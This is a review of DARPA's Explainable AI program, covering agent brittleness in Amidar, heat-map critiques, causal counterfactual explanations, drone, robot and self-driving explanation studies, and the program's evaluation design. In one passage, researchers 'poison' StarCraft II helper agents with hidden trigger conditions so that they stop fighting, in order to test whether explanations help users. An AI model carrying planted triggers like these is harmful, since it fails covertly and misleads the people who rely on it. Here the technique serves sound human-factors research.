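Charles River Analytics worked with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Brown University. Its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million, according to the company's *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*. That was the top of the range DARPA had told bidders to expect.

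The team wanted to explain an agent's actions by their causes. After a week of playing 1980s video games, they chose Amidar, in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, earns points for each new line segment and avoids five enemies. They trained an agent with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The agent usually completed most or all of the first level and seemed to play cleverly, for example by walking toward an enemy and turning away at the last moment.

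The researchers hoped to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have kept going." To generate them, they changed one thing in the game and observed how the agent responded. Its responses followed no consistent pattern, and the explanations made no sense. Druce and colleagues report that they spent a long time debugging the explanation software before they began to suspect the agent.

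They then gave the agent easy variations of the game, in which they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player to another spot. Its score fell sharply each time. The agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met but had no general rule for choosing moves in others. The team compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and can't say what the character would do in a different scene.

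Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured generalization with a copy of Amidar that they could alter. In one example, filling in a single line segment before the game began left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level but cut its reward by a factor of about ten. On boards with filled segments or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without completing a single segment. Agents trained on those two variations earned 77 and 90 percent of the normal reward, so the boards were not too hard.

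Amidar makes memorization easy. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies move on a fixed schedule, so memorizing a route works as well as understanding the game. Beginning each training game with up to 50 random moves nearly doubled the agent's reward on the altered boards. Some smaller networks also performed better when the game was changed. Longer training raised the agent's score in the normal game but made it slightly worse at handling altered ones.

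The team then tested whether two other learning algorithms, PPO and MuZero, had the same weakness. PPO adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and MuZero learns to predict what will happen and plans ahead, like Oregon State's second agent. PPO, MuZero and DQN all did badly when the test differed from the training, sometimes only subtly, though some did worse than others. After training on 10,000 levels of CoinRun, a game that can generate many different levels, PPO succeeded on 90 percent of new levels and DQN on 80 percent. The researchers also had the algorithms balance a pole for 500 steps from starting positions far more varied than those in training. PPO succeeded in 92 percent of tests and DQN in 82 percent, with MuZero in between.

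MuZero was the best of the three at keeping the pole up for 50 steps or fewer, the furthest ahead the team had set it to plan. This fits Oregon State's interest in agents that model the future. The team did not have enough computing power to make MuZero plan further ahead or to run it on CoinRun, Amidar or StarCraft II.

The Amidar result undermines the assumption in DARPA's plan that a successful model has reasons an explanation can convey. An accurate explanation of this agent would have been that it had learned to make that move in that situation. This would still have been useful to DARPA's operator as a warning not to use the agent anywhere else.

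### Heat maps of agents

Researchers had often used heat maps to explain game-playing agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen of the University of Massachusetts examined 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims about agents' behavior that rested on heat maps. Experiments or other direct evidence supported only three of the claims. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

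The three researchers turned such claims into hypotheses and tested them by changing the game. They used three kinds of heat map, including one that Dodge and Fern of Oregon State had helped develop.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the heat map is bright around it, so observers had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves sideways. It did not, and the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

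In Amidar, the heat maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. The researchers changed the display in four ways, for example by holding the number fixed or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the heat maps hardly changed. The maps therefore could not show how the agent depended on the score.

A third hypothesis came from watching the maps, where enemies seemed brighter when they were near the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness. The observers had seen a pattern that wasn't there, a temptation Georgia Tech's researchers had also noticed with question-answering systems.

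Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. They point out that blurring or hiding pixels produces pictures that the game could never display, and that people want explanations in terms of balls, tunnels and enemies. Oregon State's heat maps partly avoided this problem by changing whole objects instead of pixels. However, Atrey and colleagues tested only two games and agents trained with one learning algorithm, and the agents that played Amidar were already known to behave oddly.

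### Counterfactuals from a causal model

Charles River's own method, Causal Models to Explain Learning (CAMEL), also works with concepts that people recognize. It is a form of what DARPA called model induction, because it fits a second, readable model to an agent's behavior. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes the version for StarCraft II:

1. The program records several hundred episodes of the agent's play.
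2. From the raw game data, it calculates variables that a person would understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen.
3. It learns a causal graph that relates these variables to the agent's actions.
4. To explain an action, it searches for changes to the variables that would have led the model to a different action, and puts the result into words. For instance, the agent would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

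The model predicted the agent's actions with more than 99 percent accuracy on data held back from training. This accuracy is a good sign, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's counterfactuals are true, because counterfactuals concern situations that did not occur. For example, if strong enemies always appeared in the top half, a model could predict every action from the enemies' position even though the agent was responding to their strength.

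Even when the causal model is right, a real situation can have hundreds of true explanations, and a user has time for only a few. Suppose an agent attacks. It might be true that the agent would have retreated if the enemy had 50 percent more health, if its own side had two fewer marines, or if the enemy had 20 percent more health and its own side had one fewer marine.

In philosophers' standard example of this problem, nobody waters the flowers and they die. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people consider only the gardener's failure relevant, because watering was the gardener's job. CAMEL could rank its counterfactuals, but Druce and colleagues knew of no general way to automate this kind of judgment. A user's question can narrow the choice by naming the expected alternative, as in Tim Miller's account of contrastive explanation,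 but all three changes in the earlier example answer the question "Why didn't it retreat?"

### More trust without better predictions

The team's early user studies had mixed results. In one, 22 people worked with a system that classified pedestrians in images. Charles River Analytics reported that CAMEL's explanations increased participants' trust and acceptance but did not help them predict the system's answers.

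The other study, which used Amidar, came after the team had learned how fragile its agents were. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) designed an interface to reveal that fragility. The interface showed the difference between the agent's predicted and actual reward, and how similar the current situation was to its training. It also showed altered versions of the board, bordered in green if the agent would earn more than 75 percent of its usual reward and in red if it would not.

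Eighteen people watched the agents play, some with this interface and some without. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 4.02 with the explanations and 2.67 without, a significant difference. Average trust was 3.32 with the explanations and 2.60 without. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058), although the paper's summary calls it significant. The explanations hardly improved predictions of how well the agents would do.

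These are doubtful signs of success. The acceptance questions were about the interface, such as whether it would help a person understand the agent, so an interface with more information had an advantage. A single trust score can't show whether people learned to distrust an agent on the altered boards where it did badly.

### Working with flawed helpers

The final StarCraft II study measured whether people used an AI helper at the right times. On the team's custom map, a player defends a base with two groups of five marines and can hand one group over to the AI. Points depend on how many marines survive and how much damage the base's supply depot takes. An earlier attempt at such a study had little success because the scenario required an agent too sophisticated for people to understand in about an hour.

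This time, the researchers "poisoned" the helpers. Under certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, a helper would stop shooting and walk toward the enemy. The helpers did badly in about a third of the attacks, so players had a reason to learn when to rely on them.

Participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II. They played alone, then with a helper, and then with a helper after studying CAMEL's explanations of its behavior. Druce and colleagues report that the explanations improved participants' mental models and scores, and that they found no significant improvement without explanations. Participants became better at choosing when to use the helper. Some also learned to work around its flaws, for example by using their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter.

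This is some of the program's most direct evidence for its central idea, because understanding, reliance and performance improved together. It is also close to what DARPA wanted for its operator. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) provides further support from a separate study in which 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II. Participants predicted the agents' behavior better with explanations from a causal model than with two other kinds of explanation.

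The CAMEL study has several limitations, however. The team's paper gives the results only as charts and refers to a fuller account elsewhere. The explanations came last, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The planted flaws were simple rules about the positions, health and numbers of units, which are the kind of variables CAMEL uses to build its explanations. A naturally trained agent may fail for reasons that no short list of such variables can express, as the Amidar agent did.

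Participants also received a lot of teaching along with the explanations. In trial runs, the researchers had found that people held on to mistaken ideas about the helper. Some declared the AI terrible after a few failures and didn't want to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Many described the helper as if it were a person who got scared of big enemies or overwhelmed. So in the study, an experimenter led participants through the interface, showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play, and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them before exploring on their own. Like Oregon State's review, the study combined an explanation with a procedure for learning from it, so it did not test the explanation alone.

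Druce and colleagues suggest that a simple, consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is hard to predict. They did not test this directly, because they varied the explanations and not the AI's complexity.

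## 2018 to 2022: explaining drones, robots and self-driving cars

DARPA wanted explanations for operators supervising machines such as drones, and three teams worked on tasks closer to that job than playing a strategy game. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) explained the behavior of simulated delivery drones, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) explained the behavior of robots. Berkeley worked on explaining self-driving cars as well as image classifiers. In their later systems, UCLA and Berkeley also let people's responses change what the machine did.

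### Choosing between two drones

PARC called its system COGLE, short for Common Ground Learning and Explanation. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the "common ground" as a vocabulary for explanations that combines terms people understand with terms the software can process. COGLE's drones learn by reinforcement to carry supplies to field units in the mountains.

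Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, describe the user's task, which is to decide which of two AI-controlled drones is better for each mission. Neither drone is perfect, and the risks depend on the terrain, the flight decisions and the mission's goals. COGLE offers three kinds of explanation:

- "What" explanations compare in words what each drone does on the mission.
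- "Why" explanations attribute the difference to the drones' competencies.
- "Where" explanations mark risks on a map, such as obstacles that the user may have overlooked.

A flight plan doesn't reveal a drone's competencies, so the team determined them through counterfactual experiments. In an invented example, drone A flies around a ridge and drone B flies over it. B may be taking a risk to save time, or it may not respond to ground height at all. An experimenter could raise the ridge, change nothing else and rerun the mission. If B takes the same path however high the ridge is, the "why" explanation can be that A avoids high ground and B does not. Charles River's team had used the same kind of test to expose shortcomings in its Amidar agent.

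In PARC's user study, participants chose a drone first and saw the explanation afterward, so it could help them only on later missions. The explanations had only a small effect on how well participants learned to pick the better drone. Participants also did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Stefik and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many ways a drone's choices can combine. A drone that picks one of three altitudes at each of 20 points has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible flights, and a lesson from one may not apply to the next. The team therefore argues for showing explanations before the decision. The user would then only have to judge the plan at hand, for instance by checking an obstacle marked on the map, without having to work out general rules about the drones.

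This interpretation is sensible, but the team reached it after seeing the result and did not compare the two timings. It also conflicts with DARPA's plan to have operators review a mission afterward to learn which future tasks to delegate. COGLE's participants had trouble with that step. But people who see an explanation first may accept it without question, which is why Oregon State's After-Action Review has users state what they expect before they see one.

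LeMasurier (2024) later studied the timing of explanations in a different situation, comparing a robot that predicted problems and explained them in advance with one that explained failures after they happened. People trusted the first robot more and rated its explanations as more understandable. These ratings don't show whether people made better decisions, which was PARC's question.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

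Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles, some of them with safety caps. A video of someone opening such a bottle explains little, because the push or squeeze that releases the cap is hard to see. The UCLA researchers therefore recorded people opening bottles in a glove with 26 force sensors. From 64 demonstrations on three bottles, the robot learned two models:

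- The touch model predicts the next action from the forces on the robot's gripper. Because a gripper and a hand produce different readings, a neural network first converts the robot's readings into their human equivalent. Another network then predicts what a demonstrator would have done next.
- The action grammar describes which sequences of actions can open a bottle, much as English grammar limits which word can come next. One sequence begins with approach, grasp, push and twist. Stochastic grammars of this kind were among the interpretable models that DARPA had suggested in its call.

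The full system combines the grammar's predictions with the touch model's. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the robot has just grasped a cap. The grammar gives pushing a probability of 0.6 and pinching 0.4, and rules out pulling. The touch model gives pushing 0.2, pinching 0.5 and pulling 0.3. The products are 0.12, 0.20 and 0, so the robot pinches. The real system scores whole sequences of actions this way.

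The robot tried 31 times to open each of five bottles, two of which were not in the demonstrations. The combined system succeeded significantly more often than either model alone. The touch model did better than the grammar on the cap that had to be pinched. But it did much worse on the new bottles than on the demonstrated ones, while the grammar did about equally well on both.

The researchers then tested explanations on 150 students in five equal groups. Everyone watched the robot succeed once and fail once with the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw the grammar's plan as it developed, a picture of the gripper with the forces in color, both displays, or a written summary at the end. Students rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, all of them watched a new attempt without explanations and repeatedly predicted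 the next action from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Grammar | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Grammar and touch | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Both groups that saw the grammar trusted the robot significantly more, and predicted its actions significantly better, than the group without explanations. The touch display alone made no significant difference to either measure. The written summary improved predictions but not trust. The researchers wrote the summary themselves, made it less detailed than the live display and showed it only after the robot had finished, so this result doesn't show that words work worse than pictures.

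The gain in prediction accuracy is good evidence that the grammar display improved students' mental models, because they no longer had the display when they made their predictions. It is less clear whether the extra trust was appropriate. Every group saw the same success and the same failure, and there is no correct trust rating to compare theirs with. The new attempt also succeeded, so no student had to predict a failure.

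Trust may also change after a single rating. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that the effect of an explanation faded over several trials, until people with and without explanations trusted the robot equally. These changes did not appear in participants' survey answers, but the researchers detected them by giving people a second task to do while they supervised the robot.

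Edmonds and colleagues also conclude that the part of a system that best fosters trust need not be the part that contributes most to performance. The touch model mattered most for the hardest cap, but people gained little from seeing it. This conclusion holds for the two components as the researchers displayed them, but a clearer display of the forces might have made the touch model more useful to people. In an article for general readers, Edmonds and Zhu advise developers to treat performance and explanation as separate goals from the start. A developer didn't have to choose between the two goals, though, because the combined system opened the most bottles and its display had the highest averages on both measures.

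### Robots that infer a commander's priorities

The bottle robot's explanations changed only what people thought of it. The UCLA group wanted people's reactions to change the robots too in its next system. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a human commander works with three simulated robot scouts. The scouts have to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. They can also save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map and collect gold. Only the commander knows the relative importance of these four goals, expressed as percentages that add up to 100.

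The scouts begin by assuming that all four goals matter equally. In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts' software draws two kinds of inference from the answers:

1. An accepted route probably fits the commander's priorities better than a rejected one.
2. The commander is trying to teach, so the chosen combination of answers is probably more informative than the alternatives.

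As a simplified example of the first inference, suppose the commander accepts a direct route and rejects a detour for gold. Assume a commander who cares mostly about time would answer this way with probability 0.8, and one who cares mostly about gold with probability 0.1. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this commander cares mostly about time is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89.

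The experiment had 135 participants in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a brief reason, for example that the route was among the fastest 1 percent the scout had considered. The third group saw the brief reason and a fuller account that included the trade-offs, for example that the scout wanted to save time even if that meant less exploration and less gold.

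Yuan and colleagues measured the correlation between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking. It was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.2 means the scouts put 60 percent of pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.5 means 75 percent. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

The scouts in all three groups used the same learning software, so the improvement must have come from the commanders. Commanders who knew why a scout had proposed a route gave answers that the scouts could learn more from. This is one of the program's few demonstrations that an explanation can help a user correct a system. DARPA had labeled such correction "extra credit".

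The researchers also asked participants to estimate the scouts' current priorities. People without explanations got no better at this during the game. Those with full explanations did best, and their estimates stabilized halfway through the game, while the estimates of people with brief explanations stabilized three quarters of the way through. The additional detail improved participants' understanding but did not make their feedback significantly better. Each round had only eight possible combinations of answers, so a rough understanding may have been enough to choose a good one.

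Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants had little reason to doubt the scouts, which always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake. They left the effect on the team's performance for future work, so the experiment does not show whether better-aligned scouts achieved more.

Researchers from both UCLA projects have since moved on to household robots that use large language models. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which such robots must respect a person's preferences as well as physical limits.

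### Cars that give reasons

Berkeley's driving system had to explain a continuous stream of decisions. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, began by collecting example explanations. Their dataset, BDD-X, contains 6,984 dashboard-camera videos, about 77 hours of driving, with more than 26,000 annotations. The annotators imagined they were driving instructors and described what the driver was doing and why, for instance that the car was moving into the left lane because the school bus in front was stopping.

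One neural network, the controller, uses an attention map to predict the car's acceleration and change of course from the video. A second network writes the description and the reason. To get reasons that reflect the controller's decision and do not merely justify it, Kim and colleagues tied the writer's attention to the controller's. They compared three versions:

- With strong alignment, the writer uses the controller's own attention map.
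- With weak alignment, the writer has its own map, but training penalizes it for differing from the controller's.
- With no alignment, the writer has its own map and no penalty. The researchers call the result a rationalization.

The penalty for weak alignment is

λ × Σ αᵢ × log(αᵢ / βᵢ)

where αᵢ is the controller's attention to region i, βᵢ is the writer's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the controller gives 0.7 of its attention to a traffic light, 0.2 to the car ahead and 0.1 to some trees. If the writer's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.03. If they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so that the writer attends mostly to the trees, the sum is 1.17. The second writer would have to shift toward the traffic light.

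In one video, the controller's attention was on the vehicle in front. Both aligned versions gave that vehicle as the reason the car was slowing, while the unaligned version gave a right turn. The table shows the overall results. Similarity is a standard automatic score for how closely the reasons match the annotators'. Three judges rated the reasons for 250 video segments.

| Version | Similarity to human reasons | Reasons judged correct |
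|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% |
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% |

The judges' percentages correspond to 160, 165 and 156 segments, which are too close to show that any version was better. The percentages also don't measure whether a reason influenced the controller, since a judge can tell only whether it fits the scene. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' sentences are themselves rationalizations by people who were watching someone else drive. They also caution that a region can receive attention without affecting the controller's output. Alignment therefore makes a faithful explanation more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

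The experiments measured, on a small scale, the trade-off that DARPA had only sketched. Another penalty in training concentrated the controller's attention on fewer regions, which made its maps easier to read. Without this penalty, the average error in acceleration was 2.29 meters per second squared. The error rose to 2.68 at the setting Kim and colleagues chose for the judges' test, and to 5.02 at ten times that setting.

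### Cars that take advice

A driver who hears a wrong reason may want to correct the car. In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019), members of the Berkeley team described a model that accepts short pieces of advice from a passenger. Its weakness was that somebody had to supply the advice during the drive. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, instead trained a model on general advice, such as slowing down when the road is wet. It works in four steps:

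1. A vision network divides the image into objects such as cars, lane markings and pedestrians.
2. A second network writes an observation, such as "The road is wet".
3. A third network, which learned from the BDD-X annotations, turns the observation into a command, such as "Slow down".
4. The controller uses the command and the image to plan the car's path and speed.

In the 2018 system, the sentence came after the controller's decision. In this system it comes first and feeds into the decision, so changing the sentence can change what the car does. The sentence still does not fully explain the decision, because the controller also responds to the image directly.

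The rules made the model's driving more like a person's. The researchers measured the distance between the model's planned path for the next three seconds and the path the human driver took. For a model that received only basic commands, such as "turn" or "merge", the median error was 1.35 meters. Adding the rules reduced it to 0.81 meters, and adding the object-based vision network reduced it to 0.65.

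The team then moved the model to a driving simulator, where it sometimes failed to stop at stop markings and at red lights in heavy rain. It failed less often when the researchers typed in "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Twenty people rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5 after seeing the car's behavior alone, its behavior with attention maps and written explanations, or all of this before and after the car received advice. Explanations raised trust slightly, and the demonstration of advice raised it significantly more.

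DARPA made this one of the program's main findings. In his 2021 briefing, Turek described advisable systems as the counterpart of explainable ones, because they take in explanations and change their behavior. He reported that "advisability improves user trust significantly beyond explanations alone", citing the two Berkeley papers from 2018 and 2020. The 2018 paper has no experiment on advice or trust, so the claim depends on the 20 judges in the 2020 paper.

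The judges' ratings don't isolate the effect of advice, because people in the advice condition also saw the car drive better. They might have trusted it just as much if the improvement had come from a software update. A fair test would show everyone the same improvement and tell only some of them that it came from advice. The judges also gave no advice themselves, but watched a demonstration in which the advice worked.

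It is also unclear whether more trust was appropriate. The advice consisted of facts that the car should have detected, so a passenger would have to notice the red light first and mention it in time. The demonstration gave people reason to believe that the car follows advice, but also to keep watching the road. UCLA's scout game, where people's feedback actually guided the robots, can't settle the question because all three of its groups could give feedback.

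## 2018 to 2021: how the program was evaluated

PARC and UCLA had each devised tests for their own systems, PARC using drone missions and UCLA using medicine bottles. DARPA had planned to test every team's system on the same problems, with a government evaluator measuring the results.

### The plan of 2016

The plan is in the call for proposals, DARPA's *Broad Agency Announcement Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). It has seven steps:

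1. The evaluator gives the teams a problem, with training data or a simulator and a description of the tasks that users might face. The problems vary and become harder, so that nobody can tune a system to just one.
2. Each team trains an explainable model. The evaluator may record how many hours of human work this takes, because DARPA didn't want systems that depended on hand-coded knowledge.
3. The team combines the model with its explanation interface.
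4. A user carries out a task while the system makes decisions and explains them.
5. The decisions and explanations help or harm the user's performance.
6. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy and how well the explanations help the user understand and manage the system.
7. The evaluator also tests existing machine-learning methods on the same problem, with a basic interface, as a baseline.

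Teams were to use their own problems in the first phase and common problems in the second. At its 2016 briefing, DARPA told bidders to "avoid unique, tailored problems for each research project" and to think of problems that might grow into an open international competition. The psychology team, which had to test its predictive model without the evaluator's help, also needed common results.

DARPA envisioned three levels of testing. Developers could run fully automatic tests as often as they liked. Perhaps once a month, they could collect judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Once a year, people would take part in more intensive studies with more complex tasks. In the second phase, the evaluator would supply the participants, the ethics approvals and the data analysis.

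Automatic tests could only aid development. Gunning and Aha write that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps people. One program-funded paper, *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), tried to connect automatic tests with helpfulness to users. It identified the characteristics that made heat maps helpful and built an automatic score from them, so that developers would not have to repeat a user study after every change.

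### Four conditions

For the first phase, NRL prepared an evaluation framework with help from the psychology team. Gunning and Aha list four conditions:

- **Without explanation:** people do a task with the explainable system, but it shows them no explanations.
- **With explanation:** the system explains every decision, recommendation or action.
- **Partial explanation:** the system shows only some of its explanation.
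- **Control:** people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

An invented example shows why a study needs more than users' ratings. Analysts accept or reject each of a system's labels on 100 video clips. A decision is correct if the analyst accepts a right label or rejects a wrong one.

| Condition | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct decisions | Satisfaction with the system (1 to 5) |
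|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 | 3.0 |
| With explanation | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80 | 4.2 |
| Partial explanation | 75 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 82 | 3.6 |
| Control | 79 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 84 | 3.0 |

Full explanations raise the analysts' satisfaction from 3.0 to 4.2, but the analysts make the same number of correct decisions as before. The explanations make every label more convincing, so analysts accept eight more correct labels and eight more wrong ones.

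Charles River's Amidar study had a similar pattern. Druce and colleagues report an average explanation satisfaction score of 3.53, above the neutral score of 3, although the explanations hardly improved people's predictions. Only the group that received explanations filled in the satisfaction questionnaire, since the others had none to rate.

Each comparison in the table measures something different. The conditions with and without explanation use the same model, so a difference between them must come from showing the explanations, though not necessarily from their content, because people may respond to anything that looks like an explanation. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites a proposal to use "placebic" explanations, which carry no real information, as the baseline instead. None of NRL's four conditions used placebic explanations,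 though the Dallas team's mismatched explanations served a similar purpose.

Researchers can find out which component of an explanation matters by showing some participants only part of it, as Oregon State's tank study did. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the first group described the agent significantly better. The same comparison for heat maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

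Comparing the control with the explainable system when it gives no explanations shows how much performance drops with the explainable model. In the example, the control labels 10 more clips correctly and its users make 4 more correct decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the two models make different mistakes, and people notice some mistakes more easily than others.

A buyer would care most about how the full explainable system compares with the control. In the example, the control leads to 84 correct decisions and the explainable system to 80, but this comparison alone doesn't show whether the model or the explanations caused the difference.

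None of the four conditions measures how well a person would do without AI, or how well the system would do if nobody checked it. In the example, an analyst who accepted every label would score 80 with the explainable system and 90 with the control, so the analysts' checking adds nothing to the score in the first case and lowers it in the second. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), from outside the program, found that earlier studies reporting gains from explanations had all used an AI that was significantly more accurate than either the person or the person and AI together, so people would have done best to follow the AI blindly. Its own experiments, with 1,626 people, used three tasks where a person and the AI together could beat either alone. Together they did beat either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over simply showing the AI's confidence.

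### The first-phase evaluations

In November 2017, DARPA listed the evaluation staff. David Aha's group included another NRL researcher, two people from the contractor Knexus Research, and Michael Pazzani of the University of California, Riverside. The group was responsible for test protocols, training data, simulators, participants and baseline systems.

The teams demonstrated early versions of their systems and reported pilot studies in May 2018, according to DARPA. The formal evaluations followed in the fall, and the results came out at a program meeting in the winter of 2019.

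Gunning and Aha call NRL the program's independent evaluator, but in this phase its framework was a template. Each team picked its own test problem, trained its model, and designed and ran its own experiments. A developer who makes all these choices can easily, even unintentionally, choose a task that makes the system look better than it is.

NRL and Knexus made the design of the evaluations public but released much less of the results. Gunning and Aha's article, published in summer 2019, covers the teams' progress only up to the evaluations. The findings are in the *Phase 1 Evaluations Report*, dated May 16, 2019, by Ben Glickenhaus and Justin Karneeb of Knexus and Aha of NRL. Turek's July 2021 briefing, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, cites that report under a list of "key takeaways", but the list gives no effect sizes and does not identify the teams or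 conditions behind each item.

The teams' own published studies mostly test one system with and without explanations, or with different kinds of explanation. Few compare it with a separate, non-explainable system, so they provide little evidence about how explainability affects a system's performance.

### What became of the common problems

DARPA's November 2017 slides name four kinds of candidate problem. The table sets them beside the problems in the teams' published work.

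| Candidate | Suggested data or simulators | What teams used |
|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering | CLEVR, MovieQA | Raytheon BBN, SRI and Berkeley: different sets of questions about photographs |
| Activity recognition | ActivityNet | Dallas: cooking videos; Berkeley: photographs of activities |
| Strategy games | StarCraft II, ELF-MiniRTS | Oregon State: a tank game and Tug-of-War; Charles River: Amidar and a base-defense map |
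| Vehicle control | ArduPilot, a driving simulator | PARC: delivery drones; Berkeley: dashboard videos and a driving simulator |
| None of these | – | Rutgers: photographs and chest X-rays; Texas A&M: news stories; UCLA: medicine bottles and robot scouts |

The evaluation plan had loosened by 2019. In 2016, DARPA had called the second phase "Comparative Evaluations" and said that the evaluator would define the problems. In Gunning and Aha's article, the phase is called "Government Evaluations", the developers choose the problems with the evaluator, and common problems no longer appear in the schedule.

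Even teams that chose the same kind of problem can't be ranked. Oregon State and Charles River both used StarCraft II, but Oregon State's participants looked for faults in an agent's reasoning, while Charles River's decided when to let a helper fight for them. A larger effect for one team could be due to its explanations, agent, task or participants. Gunning and Aha had wanted to use the evaluations to place each technique's contribution within the trade-off between performance and explainability, which requires testing different techniques on the same task. The teams also presented their results in different ways. In *Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, Hoffman (2022) advised that all teams on a project use the same format for their graphs.

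There were good reasons to let teams choose, though. A method for explaining a drone's route has no obvious use in answering questions about photographs. After replacing Charles River's first StarCraft II task with a simpler one, Druce and colleagues concluded that explanations must be "highly tailored to their scenario". A shared task might have favored the few teams whose methods suited it. A compromise would have been one common task for each kind of problem, such as a fixed set of questions and photographs for the three question-answering teams.

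### 12,700 participants

Turek reported that about 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. About 10,800 of them (85 percent) were "unsupervised", meaning they worked through a study by themselves, for example on Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call, which costs more.

The total is large for this field, but it adds up people who did unrelated tasks with unrelated systems, so it doesn't make any single finding more certain. A head count also doesn't show how much each person contributed. For example, 40 people completed a total of 4,000 trials in Alipour and colleagues' supervised study of which questions a system answers well. Most crowd workers also have little in common with the intelligence analysts and drone operators for whom DARPA wanted explanations.

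### The official takeaways

One of the six takeaways on Turek's slide, that taking advice raises trust more than explanations do, can't come from the first-phase report because it depends on a Berkeley paper from 2020, a year after that report. The published studies support some of the other five much better than others.

**Users prefer systems that explain their decisions.** The best published evidence comes from SRI's image-guessing game, where players usually gave up extra points to get explanations. Charles River's acceptance ratings also support this.

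But a preference is weak evidence of a benefit. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites research in which even meaningless or random explanations improved users' opinions. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested written explanations from visual question answering systems, which in one condition received images with the color removed. Compared with people who did not read the explanations, those who did thought the system was more competent and rated its limited abilities higher.

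**Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough.** This takeaway relies most on the first-phase report. Charles River deliberately made its final task hard enough for the AI to be useful, but did not compare it with an easier one. In Oregon State's tank game, explanations helped little with the easiest decisions, but they also did not help with the hardest.

Outside the program, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) measured how much people value explanations. Participants chose between doing a task with the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with the suggestion and an explanation for a payment that varied. The researchers used these choices to calculate what the explanation was worth to each person. People valued explanations more when tasks were harder and when explanations were easier to understand.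 This supports the idea that difficulty matters, but the study measured the explanation's value to users, not their performance.

**Explanations help more when the AI is wrong.** Several published studies support this, including SRI's prediction study, Ray and colleagues' image-guessing game, and the Rutgers experiments. In the Rutgers experiments, though, part of the gain came from people being readier to expect errors, since they also became worse at predicting the classifier's right answers.

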